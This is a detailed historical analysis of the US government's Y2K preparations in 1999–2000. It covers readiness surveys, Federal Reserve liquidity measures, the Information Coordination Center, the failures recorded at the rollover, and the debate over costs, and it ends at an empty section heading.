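The oil and gas group published its figures in February. GAO found that the group had surveyed 2,500 companies and that about 1,000 had replied, representing some 88 percent of American oil and gas consumption. The 40 percent figure referred only to embedded systems. About 72 percent of the companies expected to have those systems ready by the end of June, and 94 percent by the end of September. As with the electricity survey, GAO did not check the answers.

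Readers could easily misunderstand such figures. GAO's summary said the industry was 40 percent finished testing its embedded systems, but the body of the same report said that 40 percent of those systems had reached the testing stage. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem seems to have made a similar mistake with electric power. NERC had reported that utilities were on average 44 percent of the way through their repairs and tests, but the committee wrote that 56 percent of utilities had yet to complete that work, as if the other 44 percent had finished.

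### Four assessments in 1999

The Council released its first assessment on 7 January 1999 at a press conference hosted by the Federal Trade Commission. Koskinen said he was "increasingly confident" that banks, power companies and telephone companies would have no large-scale disruptions. He worried most about organisations that had not made the problem a priority. The Council also expected failures abroad.

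The published evidence for this forecast was thin. Most of it came from trade associations, many of which had only begun to survey their members. The Senate committee complained that the report was almost entirely about how the working groups coordinated their work and contained few figures on readiness.

Two weeks later, GAO asked the Council to publish how many organisations each survey had covered and how many had answered. It also wanted associations to name the companies that replied. GAO suggested that the Council consider asking for a law requiring disclosure if voluntary surveys still left gaps. According to GAO, Koskinen replied that the April assessment gave these details "to the extent possible" and that some associations had begun naming participants, which led more companies to take part. GAO dropped its suggestion of a law after later assessments covered railways, health care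 and other missing sectors.

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion announced its second assessment on 21 April under a headline about key sectors making progress "But Substantial Work Remains". The third followed in August, and the fourth and last on 10 November. By then, Clinton (1999), in *Remarks on Y2K Readiness and an Exchange With Reporters*, said he expected "no major national breakdowns". CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported that the Council had a "high degree of confidence" in the federal government, power and water utilities, airlines, railways and telephone companies.

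The figures behind the forecasts varied a great deal in quality, as three services show:

| Service | Early 1999 | August 1999 | October–November 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Repairs and tests 44% complete on average | More than 99% of critical parts ready | 99% of the electricity supply ready |
| Telephones | Industry planned to be ready by June | – | All the carriers serving over 90% of the public ready |
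| 911 emergency call centres | Fewer than 10% of 4,300 centres had answered a survey | 37% ready | 50% ready |

The power industry made rapid progress, but less than the first row suggests, because the measure changed. The 44 percent in the GAO (1999) review was an average of work completed. NERC later counted the critical parts that were ready, and Koskinen's November figure was a share of the country's electricity supply. A utility that repaired its most important equipment first could have nearly all its critical parts ready while other repairs continued.

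Testing and a federal assessment supported the telephone companies' own assurances. Early in 1999 an industry forum tested the networks that provide local service and found no major trouble in passing calls between them. In March the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, published its own assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission was "guardedly optimistic" that disruptions would be minimal.

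Emergency call centres were the weakest of the three. Nextgov's *Half of nation's 911 centers are Y2K-ready* (1999) reported that the October figure came from more than 2,700 centres run by local governments. If the full list still had 4,300 centres, about 1,600 had not replied, and fewer than a third of all centres had said they were ready. New replies may also explain part of the rise from 37 to 50 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Offers Assurances on Y2K Fixes* (1999) reported that all but seven localities expected to finish by the end of the year. Koskinen said that police, fire and ambulance crews would still answer calls if a centre's computers failed, though perhaps more slowly, and he suggested that people keep a list of local emergency numbers.

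The Council became more confident about large networks during the year, but its other concerns hardly changed. In November, as in January, it was worried about small businesses, local governments and some developing countries.

### Telephone calls and town meetings

A family could not learn from national averages whether its own bank or power company was ready. The Council launched a free telephone line with its first assessment. Callers could hear recorded answers to common questions at any hour or speak to staff on weekdays. An expanded web site linked to agencies, companies and industry groups. Much of the information therefore came from the same organisations whose readiness people wanted to check.

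The line took more than 100,000 calls by 16 April, or about 30,000 a month. GAO gives the Council's overall average as 15,000 a month, so demand must have fallen later in the year. The web site averaged over 45,000 hits a week and received more than 3 million around the rollover. Hits overstate the number of visitors, since one person opening one page could produce several hits.

Koskinen thought people most wanted to know what would happen where they lived. The Council prepared materials for "community conversations", public meetings where local utilities, banks, telephone companies and emergency managers described their progress and answered questions. To get the meetings started, he told city representatives on a monthly call that he would attend any they could arrange within a couple of weeks. He expected four or five invitations but went to 23 meetings.

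Some towns organised themselves. NPR's *Y2K seems like a joke now* describes a group in Boulder, Colorado, that opened a shopping-mall storefront with educational videos and exhibits on storing food. One resident who stopped by urged people to think of their neighbours and not turn their homes into bunkers.

In November the Council published a booklet and a checklist that advised households to make modest preparations: store at least three days' food and water, keep copies of important records, and check home electronics. Koskinen asked people to prepare early, because even small purchases could overwhelm shops if everyone made them at the last moment.

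Advice about medicine needed the same care. Senator Dodd had asked the Council for a policy to protect 26.5 million chronically ill people. The November assessment suggested that patients refill prescriptions when they had five to seven days' supply left. This brought each purchase forward by a week at most, and Koskinen said drug makers held 90 days of finished stock. However, about a third of the manufacturers surveyed had no contingency plans.

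The president did not always give the same advice as Koskinen. Two days before he released the last assessment, Clinton told an online audience that he "wouldn't hoard food", while Koskinen was suggesting that people store enough for a weekend. The two statements were compatible, but someone who heard only Clinton's might have bought nothing, and someone who heard both might have wondered why officials disagreed.

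### The Federal Reserve's cash and loans

CNN Money's *Fed steady as Y2K looms* (1999) reported that the Federal Reserve, in addition to trying to reassure the public, had ordered about $50 billion in extra notes. To decide how much to print, officials studied withdrawals during floods and blizzards and estimated what would happen if depositors took out two weeks' worth of cash, according to American Banker's *Fed will squirrel away $50B of cash for year 2000 jitters*.

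In August 1999 the Federal Reserve (1999) said it expected to have well over $200 billion in its vaults by the end of the year, enough to replace all of the about $170 billion in notes circulating in the United States. It added that it did not expect extraordinary demand.

Banks might also run short of credit if other lenders became cautious. Early in 1999 many firms said they would cut back their trading and lending in the weeks before the date change. The Federal Reserve responded with a special lending facility for banks, thrifts and credit unions, open from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. The interest rate was 1.5 percentage points above its target rate for overnight loans between banks. According to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States*, a case study of the facility, the Federal Reserve set the rate high enough to make banks look for private loans first. But unlike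 borrowers of ordinary Federal Reserve loans, they did not have to prove that they had looked. Daily borrowing peaked at just $1.2 billion, on 30 December.

Under a separate programme, the Federal Reserve sold options to the securities dealers that traded directly with it. The options gave dealers the right to borrow overnight at a set margin above the target rate. The Federal Reserve had expected to sell about $200 billion but sold $481 billion, and the dealers used none of them. That total covers three separate periods. The options for 30 December to 5 January came to $223 billion, which was the most dealers could have borrowed on any one night around the date change.

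The options may have helped even though dealers did not use them. Federal Reserve officials had said in August that very low use would be a sign of success, since the aim was to make dealers comfortable enough to keep trading. The Yale Program on Financial Stability notes that futures prices had implied unusually costly borrowing over the year-end, and that this premium shrank substantially after an auction of the options on 27 October. Many dealers also told the New York Fed that the options had eased their anxiety.

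### Did the public stay calm?

People and banks did prepare, but there was no run on the banks. The Federal Reserve reported that currency in circulation reached $601.2 billion in December 1999, up 22.1 percent in a year. If it had grown at 8 percent, the annual average since 1980, the total would have been about $532 billion, so roughly $70 billion may have been due to Y2K. Even if Americans had taken all of that home, it would have been about $250 a person.

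They probably took much less, because the total includes cash in the vaults of commercial banks. Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch* says the Federal Reserve sent banks and other lenders about $80 billion in the last quarter of 1999, compared with $23 billion a year earlier, and that holiday shopping may explain part of the increase. Deseret News' *No big dash for cash so funds head to Fed* reported that most of the money never left the banks, but the Federal Reserve later wrote that the public had built up extra cash and then returned much of it.

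Surveys also suggest that people became calmer. The Los Angeles Times' *As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands* reported that consumers were less concerned about the problem than before and less likely to withdraw cash. One banker said only a handful of customers had made large withdrawals, mostly for holidays abroad. There were exceptions, such as a California programmer who told NPR he had bought a mobile home, a generator and a year's supply of dehydrated food.

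It is harder to show that the Council's assessments caused this calm. Worry fell as the reports improved, but people were also hearing from their own banks and knew that the Federal Reserve had printed more money. They could also take reassurance from the government's start to its 2000 fiscal year in October, which brought only small computer problems. In financial markets, the premium on year-end borrowing fell two weeks before the Council's final report, which suggests that the Federal Reserve's options had more effect than the assessments. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that publishing unfinished work did not cause the panic the oil and gas industry had feared.

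### Were officials too reassuring?

Early in 1999, Koskinen was already expressing confidence in three major industries, although the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought the data needed for a forecast did not exist. Critics also objected that his evidence came largely from organisations reporting on themselves.

Koskinen answered them at a House hearing on 4 November, in testimony published by International Information Programs. If companies were grading their own papers, he said, they would all have claimed to be compliant long ago and avoided months of bad publicity. Instead, some had admitted to being behind their competitors. Most organisations had independent reviewers for their tests, and government audits of selected power companies had found no major discrepancies. The 1998 disclosure act also kept survey answers confidential, so companies had less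 reason to lie. He conceded that he could not entirely rule out that someone had overstated their progress.

This was a good answer to the charge of widespread lying, but it did not account for organisations that never replied. About 1,500 oil and gas companies had ignored the survey published in February, and an average could not reflect any problems they had. Confidence in the banks had a firmer basis. Edward Kelley, a Federal Reserve governor, told NPR in November that examiners had inspected every bank in the country and rated over 99 percent satisfactory.

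Horn criticised the last assessment for saying too little about foreign countries whose failures could affect Americans. The information was hard to get. A World Bank survey published in January had found that only 21 of 139 developing countries were taking concrete steps to repair their systems.

The Navy's forecasts were also much gloomier than the Council's. *Y2K*, Green's online summary of an August 1999 Washington Post story, describes a Navy report that forecast probable power cuts at nearly 60 of about 400 Navy and Marine facilities. The report also predicted failures in cities including Orlando and Fort Lauderdale. Koskinen called the findings overly cautious and said they assumed the worst case. That assumption was reasonable for a base commander deciding whether to get a generator, but it would have made a poor public forecast. Earlier that month, NERC had reported that almost all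 of the power supply's critical parts were ready.

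## The date change, the recorded failures and the Council's closure

The sector working groups reported quarterly, which was far too slow for a weekend when systems might fail within minutes of each other. *On New Year's Eve, he'll be at the epicenter of Y2K action* (Dorobek, 1999) reports that Koskinen realised in early 1999 that the government needed a command center to follow the rollover as it happened. He chose Peter Kind, a retired Army lieutenant general, to run it. The Council's list of press releases dates the appointment to 23 April, seven weeks before the center had a legal basis.

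*Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (Clinton, 1999) created the Information Coordination Center (ICC) on 14 June. The ICC was part of the General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings, but the Council's chair directed its work and could name its director. Agencies had to lend it officials who understood computers, security or recovery, and it could also hire staff and contractors. The ICC was to prepare agencies and industries to exchange information, coordinate agencies' assessments of any emergency, and help restore systems if necessary. It had no emergency powers of its own, so it had to coordinate any restoration work with the agencies that did.

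Senators soon complained that the ICC was being set up too slowly. Government Executive's *Senators say Y2K crisis center is moving too slowly* (1999) reported that with fewer than 200 days left, the center had filled 15 of its 40 staff positions. Nobody had decided who would direct the teams of technicians that might have to fix failed systems. At a hearing in July, Bennett asked whether it was wise to spend $40 million to $50 million on a center the government would use so briefly. Even the lower figure was 20 times what Koskinen had once expected the whole Council to cost. Officials answered that the center was an investment in watching for later attacks on the nation's computers, according to Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* (1999).

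The first tests of the reporting system worried some of its intended users. Dorobek (1999), in *Center will monitor global Y2K status*, reported problems in routing information, and some agency officials found that filing a report took longer than they expected. The ICC planned to use fax machines, mobile phones and dedicated telephone lines if the system failed.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, mentions the late start and trouble in the December exercises but concludes that the ICC appeared to have done its job. That is a fair assessment of its work collecting reports, but because there was no major crisis, the ICC never had to coordinate the restoration of a failed network, the task senators had worried about most in June.

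### One report's route to the White House

About 175 to 200 people worked at the ICC over the rollover. Officials from the relevant federal agency ran the desk for each sector. From 28 December to 7 January, organisations reported at least twice a day, and again if their condition changed significantly. They rated their status green for normal, yellow for reduced service or red for significantly reduced service, with green as the default. An incident counted if it reduced service, whether or not a date fault had caused it.

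Industries reported through National Information Centers, most of which were trade associations that had already worked with the Council. NERC handled reports for electric power, the Air Transport Association for airlines and the Securities Industry Association for finance.

Suppose a utility's control computer had misread the date just after midnight and shut down a generator. The utility would have started repairs at once, without needing permission, and told NERC. NERC would have entered the utility's status in the ICC's reporting system, as yellow if it could supply only part of its usual power. NERC and the gas and oil associations also had representatives at the Energy Department's emergency operations center, where they could work out, for example, whether the loss of power threatened a pipeline. The department's own report on the whole power sector might have stayed green if other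 generators replaced the lost power.

Officials on the ICC's energy desk would then have compared the two reports, telephoned for details and checked the news. Their summary went to Koskinen, who could inform the president and tell reporters at his next briefing. The ICC could also hear about the failure through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). If a town had lost power, local officials could report it to their state, which could report it to FEMA.

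If the same computer had only printed "1900" in a log, the utility's status would have stayed green. An employee might have noted the error in a remarks section, but Kind told GAO that organisations varied in how much they wrote there. The system could therefore alert the White House to a blackout, but it was a poor way to count date faults.

About 750 localities in 37 states and territories filed reports on or after 1 January, and FEMA's ten regional centers contacted states that had not reported. Telephone companies used a separate database run by the National Communications System, a federal body responsible for emergency telecommunications. *Y2K Bug Doesn't Infect NS/EP Telecommunications* (Barrett, 2000) says that the database let companies report anonymously. Over the whole period, its staff shared only three Y2K trouble reports with the industry, two of them from abroad.

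Desk officers also investigated rumours. When a web site reported that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, a health official at the ICC asked the Food and Drug Administration to look into it, and the agency found the story was false.

### The satellite ground station

The most serious federal failure came at 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, which was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the standard many military systems used. A ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, could no longer process data from a satellite. Myers (2000), in *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails*, reported that the complete outage lasted two to three hours. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said the satellites remained under control throughout.

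Technicians switched to a backup that at first ran at about half the original system's capacity, according to Route Fifty's *Defense* (2000). The Defense Department said this still met its high-priority needs. It restored full service on 3 January. Because the work was secret, outsiders could not judge what intelligence the department had missed.

Officials said they had changed the system's programming to prevent a date failure and had apparently caused one, according to a news report republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000). Experts had tested each part of the patch but never the entire system, because that would have meant shutting down a critical computer. The department had skipped the whole-system test in GAO's guide, the step most likely to show that parts that worked separately did not work together.

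News of the failure also travelled slowly. Pentagon officials repeatedly told journalists that evening that the military had no Y2K problems anywhere, according to an Associated Press report carried by CBS News (2000). Hamre said he did not learn of the outage until about 2 a.m., but added that the department would not have announced it before a backup was running, because it did not want to reveal a weakness to potential enemies. The ICC relied on agencies for the information in its twice-daily reports, so it could not report a failure until the agency disclosed it.

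### Failures in everyday services

GAO had observers at the ICC, at 11 other federal organisations and at FEMA's regional centers during the rollover. Its testimony in January and its review that September give the best details of what went wrong in American services:

| System | What went wrong | How long it lasted | What happened to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-shear alerts at eight airports | Showed an error after midnight Greenwich time and stopped | 5 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes | No reported effect on flights |
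| Weather display for pilots' advice centers | Dated its data 2010 and rejected new weather data | About 2 hours | 13 centers did not receive proper updates |
| Medicare claims | Providers sent at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 | Still arriving in the weeks to mid-February | Contractors returned claims for correction |
| Medicare payments | A bank could not receive electronic transfers for six contractors | Fixed on 6 January | At least $50 million reached providers a day late |
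| Credit cards | Merchants used payment software they had not upgraded | Most corrected by 26 January | More than 470,000 duplicate charges |
| Tax payments at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | A link to the Treasury's system failed | Overnight | About $700,000 from 68 banks arrived a day late |
| Oregon welfare and child support | The tracking system had a date fault | Fixed by 7 January | Clients received payments a day late |
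| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed | Until 19 January | Staff dispatched officers by hand |
| Louisiana Medicaid eligibility checks | The system rejected 29 February as a date | About 10 hours | Other ways of checking remained available |

Wind-shear alerts warn controllers of sudden changes in wind that can endanger a plane near the ground. The alerts failed at airports including Denver, Atlanta and New York's LaGuardia. Staff restored them by restarting the computers, but the FAA had no backup. GAO pointed out that the outage could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. The outage therefore had little effect partly because of luck, which a list of outcomes does not show.

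The credit card failure was easier to prevent. More than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms had not installed an upgrade, although the software's supplier said it had warned them in February 1999. Card companies stopped settling these merchants' transactions until they upgraded, and over 5,800 had done so by 19 January. The Council could not put this kind of pressure on small businesses.

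Medicare's misdated claims came from the same sort of neglect. One contractor received about 11,000 of them in the first two weeks of January and corrected the dates electronically. HCFA told it to stop because the agency did not want contractors changing a doctor's claim without the doctor's agreement. Contractors had to send such claims back, which was slower but left providers responsible for what they had billed.

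Contingency plans limited the effects of several other failures. When the bank could not receive Medicare transfers, contractors sent the transactions on diskettes by overnight mail. In Florida and Kentucky, an automated telephone system did not process some unemployment claims, so fewer than 150 people had to mail in forms that the states had given them in advance. Guam knew that its systems for several welfare programs were not compliant and ran the programs by hand.

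### Failures that could hurt people

The Senate committee also collected cases from public and private sources, including news services. The most direct hardship on its list was in Russia's far east, where a boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost heat in winter. The list does not give the length of the outage or identify the date fault that caused it. In South Korea, an apartment building lost heat and hot water.

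Several entries concern medical equipment. Dialysis machines broke down in an Egyptian hospital, and Swedish hospitals had problems with theirs. Intensive care equipment failed at a hospital in Kandy, Sri Lanka, and mobile computers in New Zealand ambulances stopped working. GAO separately found date errors in foreign medical devices but said nobody had reported an effect on patient safety. Neither source records a death or an injury. This is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because the sources do not describe how hospitals treated patients while the equipment was out of use.

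The list also includes a failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that cut its power generation by 45 percent. American nuclear plants had only minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. Koskinen counted five plants with such faults on 1 January, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000), and the committee had counted seven by the end of February.

Even these cases are uncertain, because the committee considered its sources reliable but had not checked every incident or established that the date change caused it. Its list includes a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, with no explanation, and railway gates in Shiloh that "went down without reason". Computers and power lines also fail in ordinary years, and people who expected a date fault on 1 January were likely to suspect one whenever something broke.

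### When the repair was the fault

Some failures on the Senate committee's list resulted from efforts to prevent Y2K problems. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended to fix the Y2K problem put wrong data on water, sewer and rubbish bills, and 20,000 customers got their corrected bills a month late. The telephone company Ameritech updated its directory software to make it compliant, but the new version introduced so many errors into Milwaukee's government listings that the company agreed to reprint and hand-deliver them. An emergency call system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down on 29 December during Y2K tests.

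A failure in a system that tracked nuclear material at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site is harder to classify. After the rollover, one part of the software began naming files with a four-digit year, while the part that transferred them still expected two digits. Bridges were meant to prevent this kind of mismatch between organisations, but here both parts belonged to the same one. Staff found the fault because they tested the system over the weekend, when it did not normally run. They moved the information on magnetic tape until they had corrected it.

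When a program treated 2000 as 1900 because nobody had fixed it, the failure is evidence of what the original fault could do, while Manatee County's bills are evidence of the risk of changing software in a hurry. Counting both kinds of failure in a single total would exaggerate the damage from neglected systems and hide some of the problems caused by the repairs.

Most of the everyday failures in GAO's table were in systems that had been left unrepaired or only partly repaired. The satellite failure, the most serious federal one, seems to have resulted from a faulty repair. The sources describe too few causes to work out what proportion of all the recorded failures came from missing, incomplete or faulty repairs.

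### Why nobody has a full count

In an interview on 18 January, which Barrett's newsletter reprinted, Koskinen said he had seen a list of about 90 date-related failures around the world. The Senate committee wrote six weeks later that people had reported hundreds. It thought the full number would probably never come out, because companies and countries gained nothing by admitting to a problem they could fix quietly, and admitting it might worry customers or lead to a lawsuit.

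The US government could not make private companies report every fault. Koskinen acknowledged on 3 January that some were probably having small problems and not telling the ICC. Agencies and companies had also used the weekend to test systems before opening for business. This was good practice because they could correct many errors before customers noticed, but it left fewer failures for others to record.

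Information from abroad was less detailed. Embassies told the State Department whether services such as power and telephones seemed to be working, but they could not ask every company what had happened inside its computers. Koskinen compared their information to a user's report. The International Y2K Cooperation Center ran a web site on which 159 countries described their own condition. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany, had reported no incidents there, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

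The gap could be large. The committee's own list cites surveys in which about 5 percent of private British firms had computer failures. Some card readers in British shops failed before New Year because they checked dates four days ahead. GAO reported that this affected about 5 percent of bank-supplied terminals.

The countries may have been honest, because the international site, like the ICC's system, mainly collected reports of problems that reduced a service's capacity. A government that knew about hundreds of wrong dates on receipts could still have correctly reported, under the site's rules, that its services were normal. The site's figures therefore help rule out national blackouts but are almost useless for estimating how many programs failed.

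The record also stops early. The ICC ended its colour-coded reports on 7 January and asked federal agencies for daily emails until the end of the month, but some programs run only at the end of a month, quarter or year, and Gartner expected problems to peak in the middle of 2000. The Senate committee published its list on 29 February, too soon to include Louisiana's leap-day failure. The committee expected only minor trouble in the following months, but the people whose job was to collect reports were already leaving.

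These gaps affect small failures far more than large ones. A national blackout or a closed stock exchange would have been obvious without any reporting system, but a wrong pension calculation could have stayed in a file for years, and the person affected might never have connected it with the date change.

### The Council closes

The Y2K organisations shut down one after another in 2000. Route Fifty's *Agency IT chiefs exhale as systems sail into 2000* (2000) reports that the ICC kept 30 staff through January and planned to return to full operation from 28 February to 1 March for the leap day. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close on 1 March. According to The IT Law Wiki, the Council issued its final report, *The Journey to Y2K*, on 29 March and ended on 31 March.

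The ICC closed later. Dorobek (2000), in *Y2K center director laments what might have been*, wrote on 20 June that it had closed the previous month, but Nextgov's *Y2K lesson* (2000) gave the end of June as the official date. The staff may have left before the formal closure.

When the Council closed, the government lost a chair who reported to the president and worked only on the Year 2000 problem, along with regular meetings of departments, regulators and industry associations. The agencies kept their repaired systems, their lists of what they owned and their contingency plans. Dorobek (2000) reported in *Security advocates find it tough to ride Y2K coattails* that OMB intended to give the ICC's equipment to FEMA. FEMA and the states were also considering whether they could use the ICC's reporting system in other emergencies.

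Bennett wanted to keep more than the equipment, and on 1 February he proposed turning the ICC into a center for the government's computer security work (Dorobek, 2000, *Bennett recommends shifting Y2K resources to security*). His case grew stronger that month when attackers flooded popular web sites with traffic so that users could not reach them. Jeffrey Hunker, who worked on infrastructure protection at the National Security Council, also hoped that the ICC's experience would continue. GCN's *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (2000) reports that security experts had wanted to build on the center to restore systems after an attack.

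### What infrastructure protection inherited

The government already had a separate program for protecting power, banking, telecommunications and other essential services from attack. Clinton had begun it in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set a goal of being able to protect these services within five years. He also encouraged industries to create information-sharing centers, where companies could warn each other about threats. These centers resembled the Council's sector working groups but originated separately, in the directive.

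Officials from two infrastructure protection offices had helped run the ICC's desk for computer attacks, so they had already met the associations and agencies they would need later. Companies had the same reasons to keep quiet about an attack as about a date fault, but the 1998 disclosure act protected them only when they shared information about date failures. In 2000, members of Congress proposed a Cyber Security Information Act, which would have given similar protections to companies that shared information about attacks, but Congress did not pass it that year.

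GAO wanted the government to keep working the way it had on Y2K. In January it urged organisations to make their Y2K processes permanent, and in September it listed what had helped: regular progress reports, bipartisan oversight by Congress, partnerships with states and industry, independent checks, and plans for running services without their computers. Above all, it wanted someone to give computer security the "undivided attention" that the Y2K problem had received. Agencies could keep their better routines without the Council, but this last recommendation required a person with the time and rank to carry it out.

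Congress had a similar gap. The Senate committee found that 15 agencies shared the money for infrastructure protection and nine congressional committees supervised them, with none responsible for the whole subject. In the report announcing its own closure, the committee told the Senate to examine this arrangement.

### Closing an office, keeping its contacts

There were good reasons to end the Council. Koskinen had asked regulators, companies and governors for help with one problem with a fixed date. They might have been less willing to join an office that could later find new work for itself. Officials who had postponed other projects also needed to get back to them. Koskinen doubted that groups would do well "just meeting for the sake of meeting". Without a shared task, agencies would probably have stopped sending the senior people who made the Council's meetings useful.

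Computer security also differed from the date problem in that it had no deadline and the threat kept changing. A company that readily described a date fault might not want competitors or officials to know how an intruder had got in. Keeping the Council's name and membership would not have solved these problems.

The argument for dismantling the ICC is weaker. Officials had defended its cost in July 1999 by promising that it would help with later threats, and less than a year later they closed it. They had already spent most of the money needed to find contacts, write software and train people. Telephone lists go out of date and officials change jobs, so a successor would have had to pay for some of this work again. Kind called the closure a missed "golden opportunity", because the center had brought together people from different agencies, levels of government and industries.

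But Kind was defending an organisation he had built, and neither he nor Bennett could point to an attack that the government had handled worse without it. Most of the ICC's staff were also on loan for a few weeks, and keeping 200 people on watch for an event with no date would have been wasteful. A small permanent staff could have kept up the contacts and the reporting system, run occasional exercises, and called in the others when something happened. The ICC had already tried this on a small scale in January, when it cut its staff to 30 and planned to bring the rest back for the leap day.

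## Was a disaster averted or was the danger overstated?

Koskinen took the quiet New Year as a sign that the repairs had worked. The Australian economist John Quiggin thought it showed that much of the work had been unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argued that most of the money spent specifically on the problem was wasted, and that people could have known this by early 1999.

Their dispute mixes four questions: whether the date faults were real, whether they would have done serious harm if left unrepaired, whether the spending was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and whether the same safety could have cost less. Someone could consistently answer yes to all four. People on both sides have used evidence on one question to settle another, for example by treating a failed test as proof of a coming disaster or a needless inspection as proof that there was no danger.

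### Where the $100 billion figure came from

The usual figure for American spending is the Commerce Department's $100 billion, or about $365 per resident. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, based it on several estimates that used conservative methods. They did the study at the Council's request, in close partnership with Koskinen, and published it on 17 November 1999, six weeks before the date change.

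Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) reported that the $100 billion covered 1995 to 2001 and included money for breakdowns that had not happened yet. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* put the total at $114 billion, including $32 billion in 1998 and $29 billion in 1999. The $100 billion is therefore a rounded estimate and partly a forecast.

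The federal figure of $8.5 billion is more reliable, because OMB oversaw the agencies' budgets and reached a similar total of $8.34 billion. Koskinen gave the higher figure in the Office of International Information Programs' interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). He said the government's Y2K budget started at under $3 billion and grew as agencies found that repairs took longer than expected.

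Private estimates, most of which the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected, differed widely:

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | about $100 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | – |
| Koskinen | about $100 billion | about $200 billion |
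| A Newsweek journalist | – | $500 billion |

Koskinen reached his world total by assuming that the United States had paid about half of it. Many organisations had estimated their own costs at a dollar per line of code. Forecasts from 1996 had been much higher. According to Nextgov's *Was Y2K doom-and-gloom hype?*, some consultants had expected the country to spend as much as $300 billion and the federal government $30 billion.

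Even an exact total would overstate the cost of the Y2K problem, because many organisations replaced old systems they would soon have replaced anyway. A company that bought a computer in 1999 instead of 2001 because of the date fault spent the money two years early, but the fault did not cost it the full price. Koskinen thought the federal government had replaced old equipment with more modern systems in 20 to 25 percent of cases. Brown and Campbell also recognised that some of the spending was early investment, but did not subtract it from their total.

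### Faults that tests exposed

Tests with clocks set forward gave strong evidence that the faults were real. In Chrysler's 1997 trial, the security system failed, and so did the time clocks, without which the company could not have paid its workers. Visa found that a tenth of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. It asked banks to stop issuing such cards temporarily and later prepared to fine banks that had not fixed the problem.

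Thomas lists several more cases. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that a date fault would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. A Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When engineers tested the systems for London's Millennium Dome, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them.

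The sources for these examples vary in quality. Thomas took the missile case from a newspaper and the Swedish one from a web site, but he heard about the Dome test directly from the head of the Dome's Y2K project. He also says that one error found on BP Exploration's oil platforms was serious enough to justify the company's entire Y2K programme. He heard this from the consultants who found the error, who worked for him.

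The tests are also weaker evidence of harm than of faults. A reactor that shuts itself down costs its owner money but is much safer than one that keeps running out of control. Judging the harm at Chrysler would require an estimate of how long staff would have taken to open the doors and restart the time clocks. Few of the published cases include an estimate like that.

The food company Kraft reported that it tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10 percent used dates. Of those 83, 4 percent, or about three controllers, had a date problem. All 832 were mission-critical, because if one failed, Kraft would have to stop the process and destroy any food it could not be sure was properly cooked. The faults were real and potentially expensive, but engineers had to examine more than 270 controllers for each one they found.

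Early failures support both views. One insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Surveys before the date change found that more than 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K failures, according to a passage from the Council's final report that Quiggin quotes. The fault was therefore widespread. But the public had heard of almost none of these failures, and the Council concluded that companies could fix most of them without inconveniencing anyone.

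### The fall in the embedded-chip estimate

Some of the most frightening forecasts were about embedded chips, and the estimate of how many would fail changed more than any other. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent would fail, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Test results from the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

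Koskinen put the number of embedded chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion. With 30 billion chips, a 2 percent failure rate would mean 600 million faulty ones, and a 0.001 percent rate would mean 300,000. Some of those 300,000 could still fail dangerously, but engineers could hope to find and deal with many of them.

Part of the fall may come from counting different things. Three of Kraft's 832 controllers were faulty, a rate of about 0.4 percent, which is far above the committee's final figure. But Kraft counted complete controllers in its factories, while a count of all chips would include billions that don't use dates. A controller could also fail a compliance test just by displaying the wrong year. In February 1998, Action 2000, the British government's Y2K company, published a brochure giving failure rates of around 5 percent for embedded systems in general and 50 to 80 percent for the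 more sophisticated ones. The brochure was part of a campaign to get businesses to act.

Koskinen explained in his interview why the chips mattered less than people had feared. The chips in airport runway lights, for instance, sent information to a computer that controlled when the lights went on and off, and only that computer used the date. Engineers could protect the airport by repairing that one control system instead of replacing thousands of chips.

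Quiggin had argued that equipment was unlikely to depend on a correct date, because any that did would fail as soon as a brief loss of power reset its clock. This reasoning was sound for most devices but not all, as the 1996 leap-year shutdown at the aluminium plant had already shown.

People learned that most chips were harmless by checking them, though much of that checking looks wasteful in hindsight. Engineers at first assumed that lifts were at risk, and needed about a year of testing to find out that they were not. Testing more lifts of a similar kind was much less useful after that. How much money organisations wasted on checking chips depends largely on how quickly such results reached the people still testing.

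### What would have happened without repairs?

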